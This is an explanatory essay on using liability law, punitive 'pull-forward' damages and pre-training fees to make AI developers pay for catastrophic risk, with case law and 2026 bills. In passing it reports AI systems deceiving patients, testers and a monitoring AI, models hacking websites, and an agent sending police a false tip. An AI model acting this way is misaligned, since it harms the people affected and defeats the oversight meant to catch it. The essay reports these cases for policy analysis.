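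Weil designed the formula so that a developer gains little from preventing small incidents if the larger danger remains. Suppose the developer fixes half of the ordinary errors without changing N. It saves $150 million in compensation, but the punitive total is still $80 billion. If it halves N instead, it saves $40 billion, even if the same people are hurt in the same way. But if a developer prevents every compensable harm, nobody can sue, so it owes no punitive damages even though the catastrophic risk remains. Weil said on the AXRP podcast that this worried him.

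N can also easily exceed what a developer can pay. If extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, a firm with $10 billion can pay for an extinction risk of one in 8 million, and a firm with $1 trillion can pay for one in 80,000. For any greater risk, the near-miss award would be more than the firm could pay, which is the judgment-proof problem the award was supposed to avoid. Many people who worry about extinction from AI think the risk is far higher than one in 80,000, at least for AI development as a whole, so on their view the formula would often produce awards that no developer could pay. The threat of losing everything in a near miss might still make a developer more careful, but not in proportion to the risk.

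### A fixed rule or an estimate

Hanson wants a policy that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. It should bring large benefits if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. His rule partly meets this aim, because developers owe the largest sums only after incidents that closely resemble the catastrophe. Hanson hoped that people who agreed on the need for some caution could argue only about the values of M and F. Weil said on AXRP that Hanson also wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries.

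Weil thinks the rule would limit discretion less than it appears to. Several conditions are matters of degree, so a court would have to decide, for example, whether a partly self-improving system counts. He also finds it arbitrary to raise F to the power of the number of conditions met, and he is not persuaded that every condition should carry equal weight. He thinks the rule would track the risk only loosely, and that courts should instead target the risk itself as best they can.

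The clinical trial supports part of this criticism, because with F at 4, two disputed conditions change the damages by a factor of 16. The rule also requires some estimate of risk, since setting F at 10 instead of 2 means judging close misses to be far more alarming. But a legislature would make that judgment once for everybody, while under Weil's formula each trial would have to estimate the risk again. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, their values for N differ by a factor of 1,000, $80 billion against $80 trillion, so even a badly drafted checklist could produce more predictable awards.

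The stronger argument for an estimate is that it can account for facts missing from Hanson's checklist. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a July 2025 interview, Weil said that the risk in a case like the clinical trial would depend heavily on the system's capabilities. A system that lied to patients might not have risked much if it was too limited to do anything like building a bioweapon, but it risked a great deal if it could have built one and merely happened to have narrow goals. The checklist count would be the same in either case unless the difference affected one of the eight conditions. Developers would also get no credit for safety work that left the count unchanged.

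Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that researchers could spend a year designing a simple rule that approximates Weil's formula, trading some accuracy for predictability. Weil said this would be really valuable. A legislature could write such a rule into a statute and require juries to follow it. Without a statute, he thought an expert might present the rule to a jury, but judges were unlikely to make it binding. The rule would have to use quantities that jurors can estimate easily and that still track the risk, and Weil did not think the technical knowledge for this existed in 2024.

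### What developers know and regulators don't

Weil prefers liability to detailed safety rules mainly because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably safe, and most of the people able to find out work for the developers. Regulators who write rules must judge how large a risk is, which precautions would reduce it, and what they would cost. They will require some precautions that aren't worth taking and miss others that are. Weil thinks rules are good at getting companies to adopt established practices but poor at getting them to look for new ones. A company that has complied with every rule has little reason to do more, whereas one that must pay for the remaining risk gains from any method of reducing it, including methods regulators don't know about.

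Suppose waiting six months for better interpretability tools, which help researchers see how a model produces its outputs, would halve the extinction risk in the $80 billion example. If the developer is certain to face a near-miss suit, the delay is worth $40 billion to it. It will wait if the delay costs less than that, even if no regulator knows the tools are coming.

Courts also act later than regulators. By the time a jury sets damages, a particular system has failed in a particular way, and experts can test what else it might have done. Weil argues that any policy on AI risk, including regulation, depends on an estimate of the risk's size, and that a jury is better placed to make one. This advantage is limited because his N must reflect what a reasonable developer could have known before the failure. Under his scheme, the incident can help experts choose which dangers to investigate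 but should not lead them to raise their estimate of the risk.

His formula also requires courts to answer some of the questions he wants them to avoid. To find the elasticities, a court must work out how precautions against one injury would affect the chance of a catastrophe, which is close to asking which precautions work. The court can skip this only if all the plaintiffs suffered the same kind of harm.

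In *The case for AI liability* (2025), Weil also argued that people can't agree on safety rules in advance when experts differ so much about the danger, but that liability needs no such agreement because developers pay for whatever harm occurs. This argument is convincing for compensatory damages but much less so for pull-forward damages, which charge for harm that hasn't occurred. Weil conceded the point to The Cognitive Revolution a month later, saying that punitive damages have a "quasi ex ante quality". He still thought it easier to estimate the risk from one system that had failed than the risks from many that had not.

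Another objection is that liability may discourage developers from acquiring the knowledge Weil wants them to use. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks they understand poorly. He concludes that governments or neutral experts must be able to check that developers are investigating and disclosing these risks.

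Pull-forward damages could make the problem worse. If a test showed that the chance of extinction was one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, N would rise from $80 billion to $800 billion. A developer that intended to release the system anyway might prefer not to run the test. Weil's N includes what the developer reasonably should have known, so skipping an obvious test would not lower it. But the court would have to decide which tests a reasonable developer runs, and Weil favours strict liability partly because courts are poorly equipped to make such judgments.

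### Weil's additions in 2025 and 2026

The July 2025 interview set out more precisely how common near misses must be. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and developers and insurers can pay at most $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. For a developer to expect to pay that much, there must be at least a 1 per cent chance of a near miss that costs it the full $1 trillion. In general, if the harm from the catastrophe is n times the most anyone can pay, near misses must be at least n times as likely as catastrophes. Here the court would charge the expected harm divided by the chance of a near miss, whereas in the clinical trial Weil charged only the expected harm.

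Weil added that a lower chance might be enough if the necessary precautions were cheap. For example, an expected charge far below the full $1 billion would persuade the firm to buy the $50 million safety measure. If near misses were too rare even for that, or if a system carried something like a 5 per cent chance of extinction, he would want a regulator to be able to stop the system's training or deployment. He wasn't optimistic that politicians would create such a regulator.

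Weil also explained how he would treat misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with an AI system's help. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, described someone who uses a model to create a disease that makes a few people ill but fails to spread. Weil would allow pull-forward damages in that case if the developer was liable at all. A developer that had omitted reasonable safeguards would be liable. If the developer had reasonable safeguards in place, Weil would ask whether releasing the model did more good than harm overall, because a generally useful model will also be somewhat useful to criminals. He does not want to discourage a release whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer. For systems that cause harm against their users' wishes, he would hold developers strictly liable.

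Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which is more modest than his theory. The bill covers harmful conduct by an AI system that would be a tort if a person did it. The model's developer is liable if neither the user nor a company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. Weil's example is a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business and doesn't know that the agent is stealing people's identities. As he describes it, the bill makes someone pay for the harm done, but not for a catastrophe that might have happened.

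Weil has not dropped the larger proposal. According to Ramakrishnan, the *Oregon Law Review* will publish the original article in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, with a subtitle that mentions punitive damages.

In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript on strict liability he finished in July 2026, Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with failures that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could treat the release itself as careless if the remaining danger was too great.

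Shavell argued that a judgment-proof firm has more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan also applies this point to AI. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $5 trillion with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability with only compensatory damages, the developer chooses the more dangerous release.

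Pull-forward damages would give the developer a reason to choose the safer release even under strict liability. The expected harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the dangerous one, so a near miss would cost the developer $40 billion more if it had chosen the dangerous one. That difference would affect its decision only if it expected a near miss to reach court before the disaster did.

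## The case that punitive damages are for blameworthy conduct, and the limits American law sets

Hanson and Weil would use punitive damages as a price for taking a risk, but American law mostly uses them as punishment. The Supreme Court has called them "private fines levied by civil juries", in a passage McMichael and Viscusi quote in *Bringing Predictability to the Chaos of Punitive Damages*. According to Sharkey's *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (2013), the Court has all but rejected economic deterrence in favour of retribution, the idea that wrongdoers should get what they deserve. On that view, punishment should depend on what the defendant did and knew, so a developer that took proper care doesn't deserve punishment for a catastrophe that never happened, however large the expected harm.

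### Punishment and price

A $20 fine for blocking a fire hydrant costs a driver the same as a $20 parking fee, but everybody understands the fine as a rebuke for doing something wrong. Retributivists think the purpose of punitive damages is to deliver that kind of rebuke, so a court should not impose them on someone who behaved properly.

Two hypothetical developers each release a system that carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and does $400 million of harm. One spent two years testing its system and found no sign of the flaw. The other saw its system deceive the testers and released it anyway to beat a competitor. If a court puts the expected catastrophic harm at $80 billion in both cases, both developers would owe $80 billion under Weil's formula, but a retributivist would punish only the second.

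Retributivists object to punishing people who were not at fault, but they can accept punishment for near misses. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, and a reckless developer whose system happens to hurt only a few people may deserve as much blame as one whose system hurts thousands.

The objection is also about procedure. A prosecutor who wants a company fined for a crime must prove its guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. McMichael and Viscusi point out that punitive damages come with none of the protections of criminal law. Under Weil's proposal, a civil jury could impose an $80 billion penalty on a company that broke no rule, based on a risk estimate that half the experts in the field might reject.

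Weil answers that compensation can deter too little whether or not the defendant behaved badly. On AXRP, he gave the example of an injury for which only one victim in 10,000 sues. The other 9,999 go uncompensated even if the defendant meant no harm, and the defendant's next decision will be just as distorted as if he had. A careful developer's decisions are distorted in the same way if it never pays for the risk of extinction.

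A retributivist can accept all this and still object to punitive damages as the remedy. If society wants developers to pay for risk, it can charge them a tax or fee, which carries no blame. This argument concedes a good deal to Weil, since the developer would pay either way. But the choice of remedy matters in practice because American courts apply constitutional limits to punitive damages that they don't apply to taxes.

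The retributive view may also cover some developers who consider themselves careful. A company that believes its system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and releases it for $1 billion in profit, has accepted $80 billion of expected harm to other people. Even if its engineers did every test properly, the decision to release the system would be hard to defend unless the public benefits were enormous, and a retributivist could reasonably call it blameworthy. This judgment depends on what the developer believed, whereas Weil would also charge a company that should have known about the risk but didn't.

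### Malice, recklessness and the careful developer

The legal rule largely follows the retributive view. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* describes the usual tests as ranging between an unjustified intent to harm and "reckless disregard of the interests of others". Gross negligence (very careless conduct) typically isn't enough. The typical case was once an assault or an insult such as spitting on someone, but many newer cases involve accidents that a defendant caused recklessly.

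Recklessness usually means that the defendant knew about a serious risk and went ahead without a good reason. Weil told AXRP that it requires conduct so bad that even an ordinary unreasonable person would have avoided it. Few plaintiffs meet the standard. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) cites figures from America's 75 largest counties in 1996, where plaintiffs received punitive damages in 4.5 per cent of all the trials they won and 24 per cent of those they won for intentional torts.

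In Weil's clinical trial example, the company relied on a second AI system to monitor the first, and the first deceived the monitor. A jury might think the company was careless. It would probably need more evidence to find the company reckless, such as an internal test that the monitor had failed and managers had ignored. Weil thinks that plaintiffs will be unable to prove recklessness in most cases of AI harm.

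A plaintiff should easily be able to prove that an AI developer knew its technology could cause a catastrophe. AI companies say so publicly, and Anthropic's prospectus lists human extinction among its risk factors. But general knowledge of danger doesn't make a company reckless, since every car manufacturer knows that people will die in its cars. The plaintiff would also have to show that the developer knew about a more specific danger and had no good reason to accept it.

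Repeated incidents could supply that knowledge. By October 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked government websites or other companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (2026) includes the example of an Anthropic agent that tried to complete visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic seems to have discovered this months later, while searching old logs. If a company learns of such behaviour and does nothing, a jury could more easily call the next incident reckless.

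The requirement also gives developers another reason not to test for dangers, since recklessness depends largely on what the defendant knew.

### What the Supreme Court allows

State law determines when a court can award punitive damages, but the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment limits their size. The Supreme Court developed these limits in four cases between 1993 and 2007, and set a stricter limit for maritime cases in 2008.

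| Case | Compensation | Punitive award the Court reviewed | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXO v. Alliance (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| BMW v. Gore (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Struck down |
| State Farm v. Campbell (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Struck down |
| Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Returned to the state court |
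| Exxon v. Baker (2008) | $507.5 million | $2.5 billion | 5 to 1 | Reduced to 1 to 1 |

The award to test against these limits comes from the earlier example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. It is $80 billion in punitive damages on $400 million of compensation, a ratio of 200 to 1. With the harm-weighted average, the ratio is 500 to 1 for the people the system deceived and 100 to 1 for those hurt by its ordinary errors.

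**TXO v. Alliance.** TXO, an oil and gas company, wanted to reduce the royalties it owed Alliance Resources under a lease in West Virginia, so it brought a baseless claim that Alliance's title to the oil and gas was in doubt. Alliance spent $19,000 on lawyers to defeat the claim, and a jury added $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the award. The leading opinion compared the $10 million with the millions of dollars in royalties that Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. It also used a West Virginia court's example, in which a man who fires wildly into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses can owe far more than a small multiple of $10.

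This case offers the most support for pull-forward damages. If a court counted the $80 billion of expected harm as potential harm, the ratio in the AI example would be about 1 to 1. But TXO intended to cheat Alliance, and the gunman was reckless, so neither resembles a developer that took care.

Lower courts have also considered potential harm in ordinary injury cases. In *State Farm at Three*, Goldman and Levin describe a Georgia case in which a court upheld $200,000 in punitive damages against a drunk driver, on $8,801 of compensation, because the victim could have died. A Wisconsin court similarly upheld $225,000 on $2,000 of compensation. Goldman and Levin, whose law firm had represented BMW, think this reasoning is wrong. They agree with a dissenting judge in Georgia that almost any serious injury could have been fatal, so the limit would mean little if courts always counted a possible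 death.

In *BMW v. Gore*, an Alabama jury awarded Ira Gore $4,000 for the lower value of a new car that BMW had repainted without telling him, and $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award, but the US Supreme Court still found it grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct. It also held that defendants must have fair notice of what conduct a state will punish and how severe the penalty may be.

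The $80 billion award does badly on these tests. A careful developer's conduct is hardly reprehensible, and penalties in AI legislation are tiny by comparison. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, so the award is 80,000 times larger than the maximum penalty for one violation.

**State Farm v. Campbell.** Curtis Campbell caused a fatal crash in Utah. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle the claims against him for the $50,000 his policy covered, and a jury then found him liable for more than three times as much. The Campbells sued State Farm for bad faith. Sharkey reports that their lawyer asked the jurors to hold the company accountable for its conduct across the country. The jurors awarded $145 million in punitive damages, which Utah's highest court upheld.

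The Supreme Court struck the award down. It said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and suggested that four times might be close to the limit. When the compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount. The Court left room for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes little economic loss, or when the injury is hard to detect or value.

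If compensation is $400 million, a 9-to-1 limit allows $3.6 billion in punitive damages, a 4-to-1 limit allows $1.6 billion, and a 1-to-1 limit allows $400 million. Even the highest of these is 4.5 per cent of the expected catastrophic harm.

The limit would also change what the developer gains from its safety work. If the developer halved the risk of extinction, the formula would still give $40 billion, far above the $3.6 billion limit, so the developer would save nothing. If the developer prevented $1 million of ordinary harm, it would save $10 million, because the limit rises and falls with compensation. Weil designed his formula to produce the opposite incentives.

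Lower courts have taken the single-digit guideline seriously. Goldman and Levin examined 199 decisions issued after *State Farm*, up to April 2006. Courts allowed double-digit or higher ratios in 24 of the 40 cases where compensation was below $25,000, and compensation was $12,000 or less in all but one of those 24. Courts were much more suspicious of such ratios when compensation was larger, so the exceptions help least in a case worth $400 million. They might apply to an AI incident that did $10,000 of harm, but recovering $80 billion would require a ratio of 8 million to 1.

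Jesse Williams smoked Marlboro cigarettes for decades and died of lung cancer. His widow argued that Philip Morris had misled him about the danger, and an Oregon jury awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. The defendant cannot raise the defences it might have against each of them, and the jury would have to guess how many there were and how badly they were hurt. Jurors may still consider harm to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was.

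This is a bigger obstacle to pull-forward damages than the ratio, because almost all of the $80 billion is for harm to people outside the suit. The Court also said that the "potential harm" in its earlier cases meant potential harm to the plaintiff.

Suppose the $400 million compensates 4,000 plaintiffs for $100,000 each. Extinction would have killed all of them, a loss of $40 billion at $10 million a life. If that is the potential harm, the $80 billion award is only twice the potential harm. But if the court multiplies the loss by its one-in-a-million probability, the potential harm to the plaintiffs is $40,000. In *TXO*, the leading opinion did not discount the lost royalties by the chance that the scheme would succeed, so a plaintiff's lawyer could argue for the larger figure. A judge might ask why the lawyer discounts the harm when calculating the award but not when calculating the ratio.

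Weil could argue that the awards he proposes punish a developer for creating a risk, not for injuring people outside the suit. The developer could also contest the risk estimate at trial, which partly answers the Court's worry that defendants could not raise defences. But jurors would still have to estimate the number of possible victims and the chance that each would be hurt, so the Court's other worry remains.

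The limits are less firm than they appear in the opinions. Oregon's highest court upheld Williams's award again on state-law grounds, and the Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal, so a ratio of 97 to 1 survived. Applied to $400 million, that ratio gives almost $39 billion. But the evidence in that case showed that the company had deceived smokers for decades.

*Exxon v. Baker* arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and its compensatory award of $507.5 million is the closest in size to the AI example. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which an appeals court cut to $2.5 billion. The Supreme Court reduced them further, to the amount of compensation. The same limit would allow $400 million in the AI example. The Court was concerned that similar defendants faced wildly different awards, though it declined to rely on jury research that Exxon had funded. It was applying maritime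 law rather than the Constitution, so the decision doesn't bind state courts in other kinds of cases, and Congress could change the rule. The Court also accepted that a higher ratio might be right where a wrong is hard to detect.

In two recent awards against manufacturers, the ratio of punitive damages to compensation was in single digits, far below 200 to 1. A Missouri jury ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay more than $4 billion in punitive damages to women who said its talcum powder had given them ovarian cancer. In 2020, an appeals court cut this to about $1.6 billion, with compensation of roughly $500 million. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, in addition to Tesla's share of the compensation, about $43 million. Tesla challenged the verdict.

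McMichael and Viscusi think the present limits leave too much uncertainty. They counted at least 167 punitive awards of more than $100 million since 1980, 89 of them after *State Farm*, and found the amounts roughly as predictable as the number of deaths in catastrophic floods. They propose a firm limit of three times compensation, with a separate calculation based on the value of a statistical life when someone is killed or injured. That 3-to-1 limit would allow up to $1.2 billion in punitive damages in the AI example.

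### Bedbugs, and harm to society

A few months after *State Farm*, a federal appeals court decided *Mathias v. Accor*, which is more favorable to the economic view. A Chicago motel knew it had bedbugs, refused to pay for an exterminator to treat the building, and kept renting out infested rooms. Clerks told guests the insects were ticks. Two guests received $5,000 each in compensation and $186,000 each in punitive damages, a ratio of about 37 to 1.

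Judge Richard Posner, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, upheld the award. He noted that the motel's conduct was outrageous, that the harm was small and hard to value, and that the motel might have profited by hiding the infestation. He also wrote that someone who is caught only half the time should pay twice as much when he is caught, which matches the Polinsky–Shavell formula with p at one half.

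The case shows that a court can use the multiplier without violating the Constitution, at least when the defendant acted deliberately. It is less useful for AI catastrophes. A ratio of 37 to 1 on $400 million in compensatory damages would give about $15 billion in punitive damages, and Goldman and Levin note that Posner later said a cap on the ratio makes sense when compensation is large. Posner's argument about detection also concerns harm the motel had actually done to other guests. If an AI system hid its deception so well that only one victim in ten could sue, the argument would support total damages of ten times the harm, or $4 billion.

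In a 2003 article, Sharkey argues that courts have long used punitive damages, without admitting it, to make defendants pay for harm to people outside the suit. She would have juries do this openly, as compensation, by awarding one sum for the plaintiff and another, called societal damages, for others whom the defendant directly harmed. If a factory had poisoned four wells, doing $100,000 of harm at each, and only one neighbour sued, the total would be $400,000. The Polinsky–Shavell formula gives the same total when p is one in four, but Sharkey would give the other $300,000 to the absent victims or a fund.

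Sharkey read *State Farm* mainly as a limit on punishing companies for what they do in other states, which would leave a state free to charge for harm to its own people. *Philip Morris* later made that reading harder to apply to punitive damages, because the Court also barred punishment for injuries to other Oregon smokers. A state might still be allowed to charge for such harm as compensation. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected harm of $10 a person, so California could charge about $390 million for its 39 million residents. That is close to a 1-to-1 ratio, but only half a per cent of the worldwide figure.

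A more basic difficulty is that Sharkey's damages cover real losses to identifiable people or to society, but a near miss leaves the rest of the world unharmed. To award them, a court would have to treat exposure to a one-in-a-million risk as a loss in itself, and American courts rarely compensate people for a danger that has passed.

### Who should receive the money

Each patient in Weil's clinical trial example receives a huge windfall of $20 million in punitive damages, but the developer's incentives depend on what it pays, not on who gets the money. Sharkey observes that the recipient's identity doesn't matter under either the retributive or the economic account of punitive damages.

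Hanson and Weil would both send some of the money to recipients other than the victims. In a note he added to *Foom Liability* in June 2024, Hanson says that victims should receive "not much more than D", and that the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient. D is the total award, so he probably meant H, the harm they suffered. Weil would have legislatures divert part of the award to a fund for AI safety. There are precedents for this. In 2003, Sharkey counted eight states with split-recovery laws, which send a percentage of punitive damages to a state or court-administered fund.

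Victims still need a reason to sue. If the patients in the clinical trial kept 5 per cent of their punitive damages, each would receive $1 million on top of compensation, so the fund could take most of the money without discouraging lawsuits.

Settlements are a greater problem. Suppose a plaintiff expects to win $100 million in punitive damages, of which a fund would take 75 per cent. The developer would pay $100 million and the plaintiff would keep $25 million. Both would do better by settling before the verdict for, say, $50 million. The fund would then get nothing, and the developer would pay half of what the formula requires. Sharkey lists collusive settlements among the objections to her own proposal. A statute could also give the fund its share of settlements, but the parties might then describe most of the payment as compensation.

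Giving the state a share could also create a constitutional problem. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines did not apply to punitive damages between private parties, but it limited the holding to cases where the government had no right to a share. A developer ordered to pay $60 billion into a public AI safety fund would argue that the payment was a fine.

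### Changing the rule by statute

Weil accepts that courts are unlikely to adopt his proposal on their own. State courts would have to abandon the recklessness requirement, and the Supreme Court would have to accept that developers had fair warning. He pointed out on AXRP that courts had ignored the same advice from Polinsky and Shavell, who are far more prestigious than he is. He still wants plaintiffs to make the argument, because it would be valuable if even one state agreed, and a defeat could draw legislators' attention to the issue.

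A legislature has more freedom than a court. It could drop the recklessness requirement for AI alone, which Weil thinks would be odd for a court to do. It could also announce the rule before anyone was hurt, so developers would know they might have to pay for catastrophic risk even if they had been careful. Weil suggests this might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about notice.

A statute would give clear notice of the rule, but not necessarily of the amount, because experts' estimates of N differ widely. A statute based on Hanson's checklist would give better notice of the amount.

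Notice is only one of the constitutional objections. A statute that called the award punitive damages would still face the single-digit guideline and the ban on punishing harm to people outside the suit. A legislature might do better to set the sum as a statutory penalty. In 1919, the Supreme Court allowed two passengers to collect $75 each from an Arkansas railway that had overcharged each of them 66 cents, a ratio of more than 100 to 1, because state law had fixed a range of penalties. Courts have generally given legislatures more latitude than they give juries, but nobody has tested whether that latitude extends to a penalty of $80 billion.

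Political support may also be hard to get. Weil told AXRP that laws making it easier to sue almost never pass, and that what politicians call tort reform nearly always limits liability. State legislators he had spoken to were also wary of the technology companies. He thought the chances would be better if Congress were seriously considering a ban or pause on advanced AI, because making companies pay for risk would then look moderate.

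### The AI liability bills of 2025 and 2026

The AI liability proposals that senators debated in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about harm that had actually occurred. On 29 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call reports that the bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users. At a hearing the next day, Hawley said that if an agent crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". By the evening of 1 October, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced legislation on hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

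As these reports describe it, the legislation does not mention punitive damages. But a plaintiff who proved reckless design would already have shown the state of mind that most states require for them. The rule would not cover careful developers, which fits the retributive view but not Weil's. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to adopt strict liability instead, which would make careful developers liable too, but ordinarily only for compensation.

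Other proposals that autumn differed more from Weil's. Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

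At the state level, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 would likewise make developers pay only for harm already done. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Backs Bill That Would Limit Liability for AI-Enabled Mass Deaths*, reports that an Illinois bill would instead shield AI developers from liability in some cases where people use their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or to do at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Such a law could weaken the argument for pull-forward damages even in smaller cases. Weil's awards stand in for compensation that a developer would owe after a catastrophe but that no one could collect, and a shielded developer could argue that it would have owed nothing.

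## The case for pricing catastrophic risk before any incident

A government could charge developers a fee or tax for catastrophic risk before they train or release a system, without waiting for someone to be hurt and win a lawsuit. This would also avoid the constitutional limits on punitive damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes such a fee and explains why he prefers it to pull-forward damages.

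### Four objections to pull-forward damages

Trout's first objection is that the remedy is unprecedented. It might violate the Due Process Clause, and it would require changing tort law as a whole. If courts let juries punish careful defendants for harm that never happened, the rule would apply to chemical plants and carmakers as well as AI developers. This objection is much weaker against a statute that covers only AI.

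He also doubts that small harms correlated with uninsurable risk will be easy to find. If a system's everyday failures were unrelated to the way it might cause a catastrophe, courts would have no suitable cases in which to charge for the catastrophic risk. Where suitable cases did arise, he expects courts' estimates of that risk to be ad hoc, to vary widely and to miss much of what experts and developers know. Evidence about AI incidents and expert forecasts can partly test both claims.

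Trout's last objection is that developers would receive an indirect and noisy signal. A developer considering a safety measure would have to guess whether a near miss would happen, whether the victims would sue, how large a risk the jury would find, and whether an appeal court would cut the award. Trout suspects that some developers would rather invest in lawyers. Suppose a developer expects a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion award. A $50 million safety measure that halves the risk would reduce its expected liability by $50 million, but a $20 million legal team that halves its chance of losing would achieve the same reduction without making anyone safer. Ordinary damages also create this temptation, but it grows with the size of the award and the number of points a lawyer can dispute.

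### A fee for each training run

Under Trout's scheme, the government would promise to pay for disasters too large for private insurance and would charge developers for the promise. Every developer whose training runs exceeded a set amount of "effective compute" would have to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. The scheme has five steps:

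1. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, draws up disaster scenarios and estimates how much harm each would do.
2. About once a year, it asks experts, including the developers, how likely a system of a given size is to cause each disaster within a given period.
3. It uses the answers to fix a scale of fees until the next survey.
4. Developers pay a fee for each training run. A developer that skipped the last survey may not train a new frontier model.
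5. The government spends the revenue on public purposes, including AI safety research.

The promise to pay is worthless if humans go extinct, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay the damages either. The fee still works as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to other people.

The $10 billion firm in the earlier example runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm and refuses a $50 million measure that would remove the risk. Its fee would be $1 billion. If taking the measure cancelled the fee, the firm would pay for the measure even if it thought a near miss was impossible. It couldn't escape the fee through bankruptcy, because it would have to pay before training the system. If the expected harm were $80 billion, the firm couldn't pay, so the fee would act as a ban.

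This works only if the fee falls when the developer takes more care. Trout criticizes the fees that the American government once charged nuclear plants for a similar indemnity. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so the only way to pay less was to design a smaller plant. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, which has the same weakness. If two developers use the same compute, but one runs a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and the other a one-in-ten-million risk, the expected harms are $80 billion and $8 billion. A scale based only on compute would charge them the same. Trout also mentions individualized fees, which the scheme seems to need, but experts would then have to judge each developer's methods as well as the size of its models.

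Trout would distribute some of the research money through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. The government would add nothing if one developer gave the whole $4 million. Safety research helps every developer, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. The formula is meant to correct for this.

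### Rewarding experts for honest answers

Developers know a lot about the risks of their own systems, but they would pay more if they admitted them. Trout would therefore score the survey with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. The score is

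log(x/y)

where x is the share of respondents who gave that answer and y is the average share they predicted (strictly, the geometric mean). Respondents earn a second score for accurate predictions.

Suppose the survey asks whether a type of system has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a certain disaster. Before doing any research, the experts think the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In their own work, 40 per cent of them will find warning signs if the system is dangerous, and 10 per cent will find false ones if it is safe.

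An expert who finds warning signs now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, since 40/(40 + 10) is 0.8. She predicts that 34 per cent of experts will answer yes (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10). By the same reasoning, an expert who finds nothing puts the chance of danger at 40 per cent and predicts that 22 per cent will answer yes.

If the system is dangerous and everyone is honest, 40 per cent answer yes. The average prediction was about 26.2 per cent, so a yes scores log(0.40/0.262), or 0.42. The table gives the other scores and each expert's expected score for each answer.

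| Answer | Score if the system is dangerous | Score if it is safe | Expected by an expert who found signs | Expected by an expert who found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| No | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Both experts do best by telling the truth. The worried expert gains by saying yes because her discovery suggests that others have made it too, and that those who haven't will underestimate how many have. A system that rewarded agreement with the majority would push her to say no, since most respondents answer no in either case.

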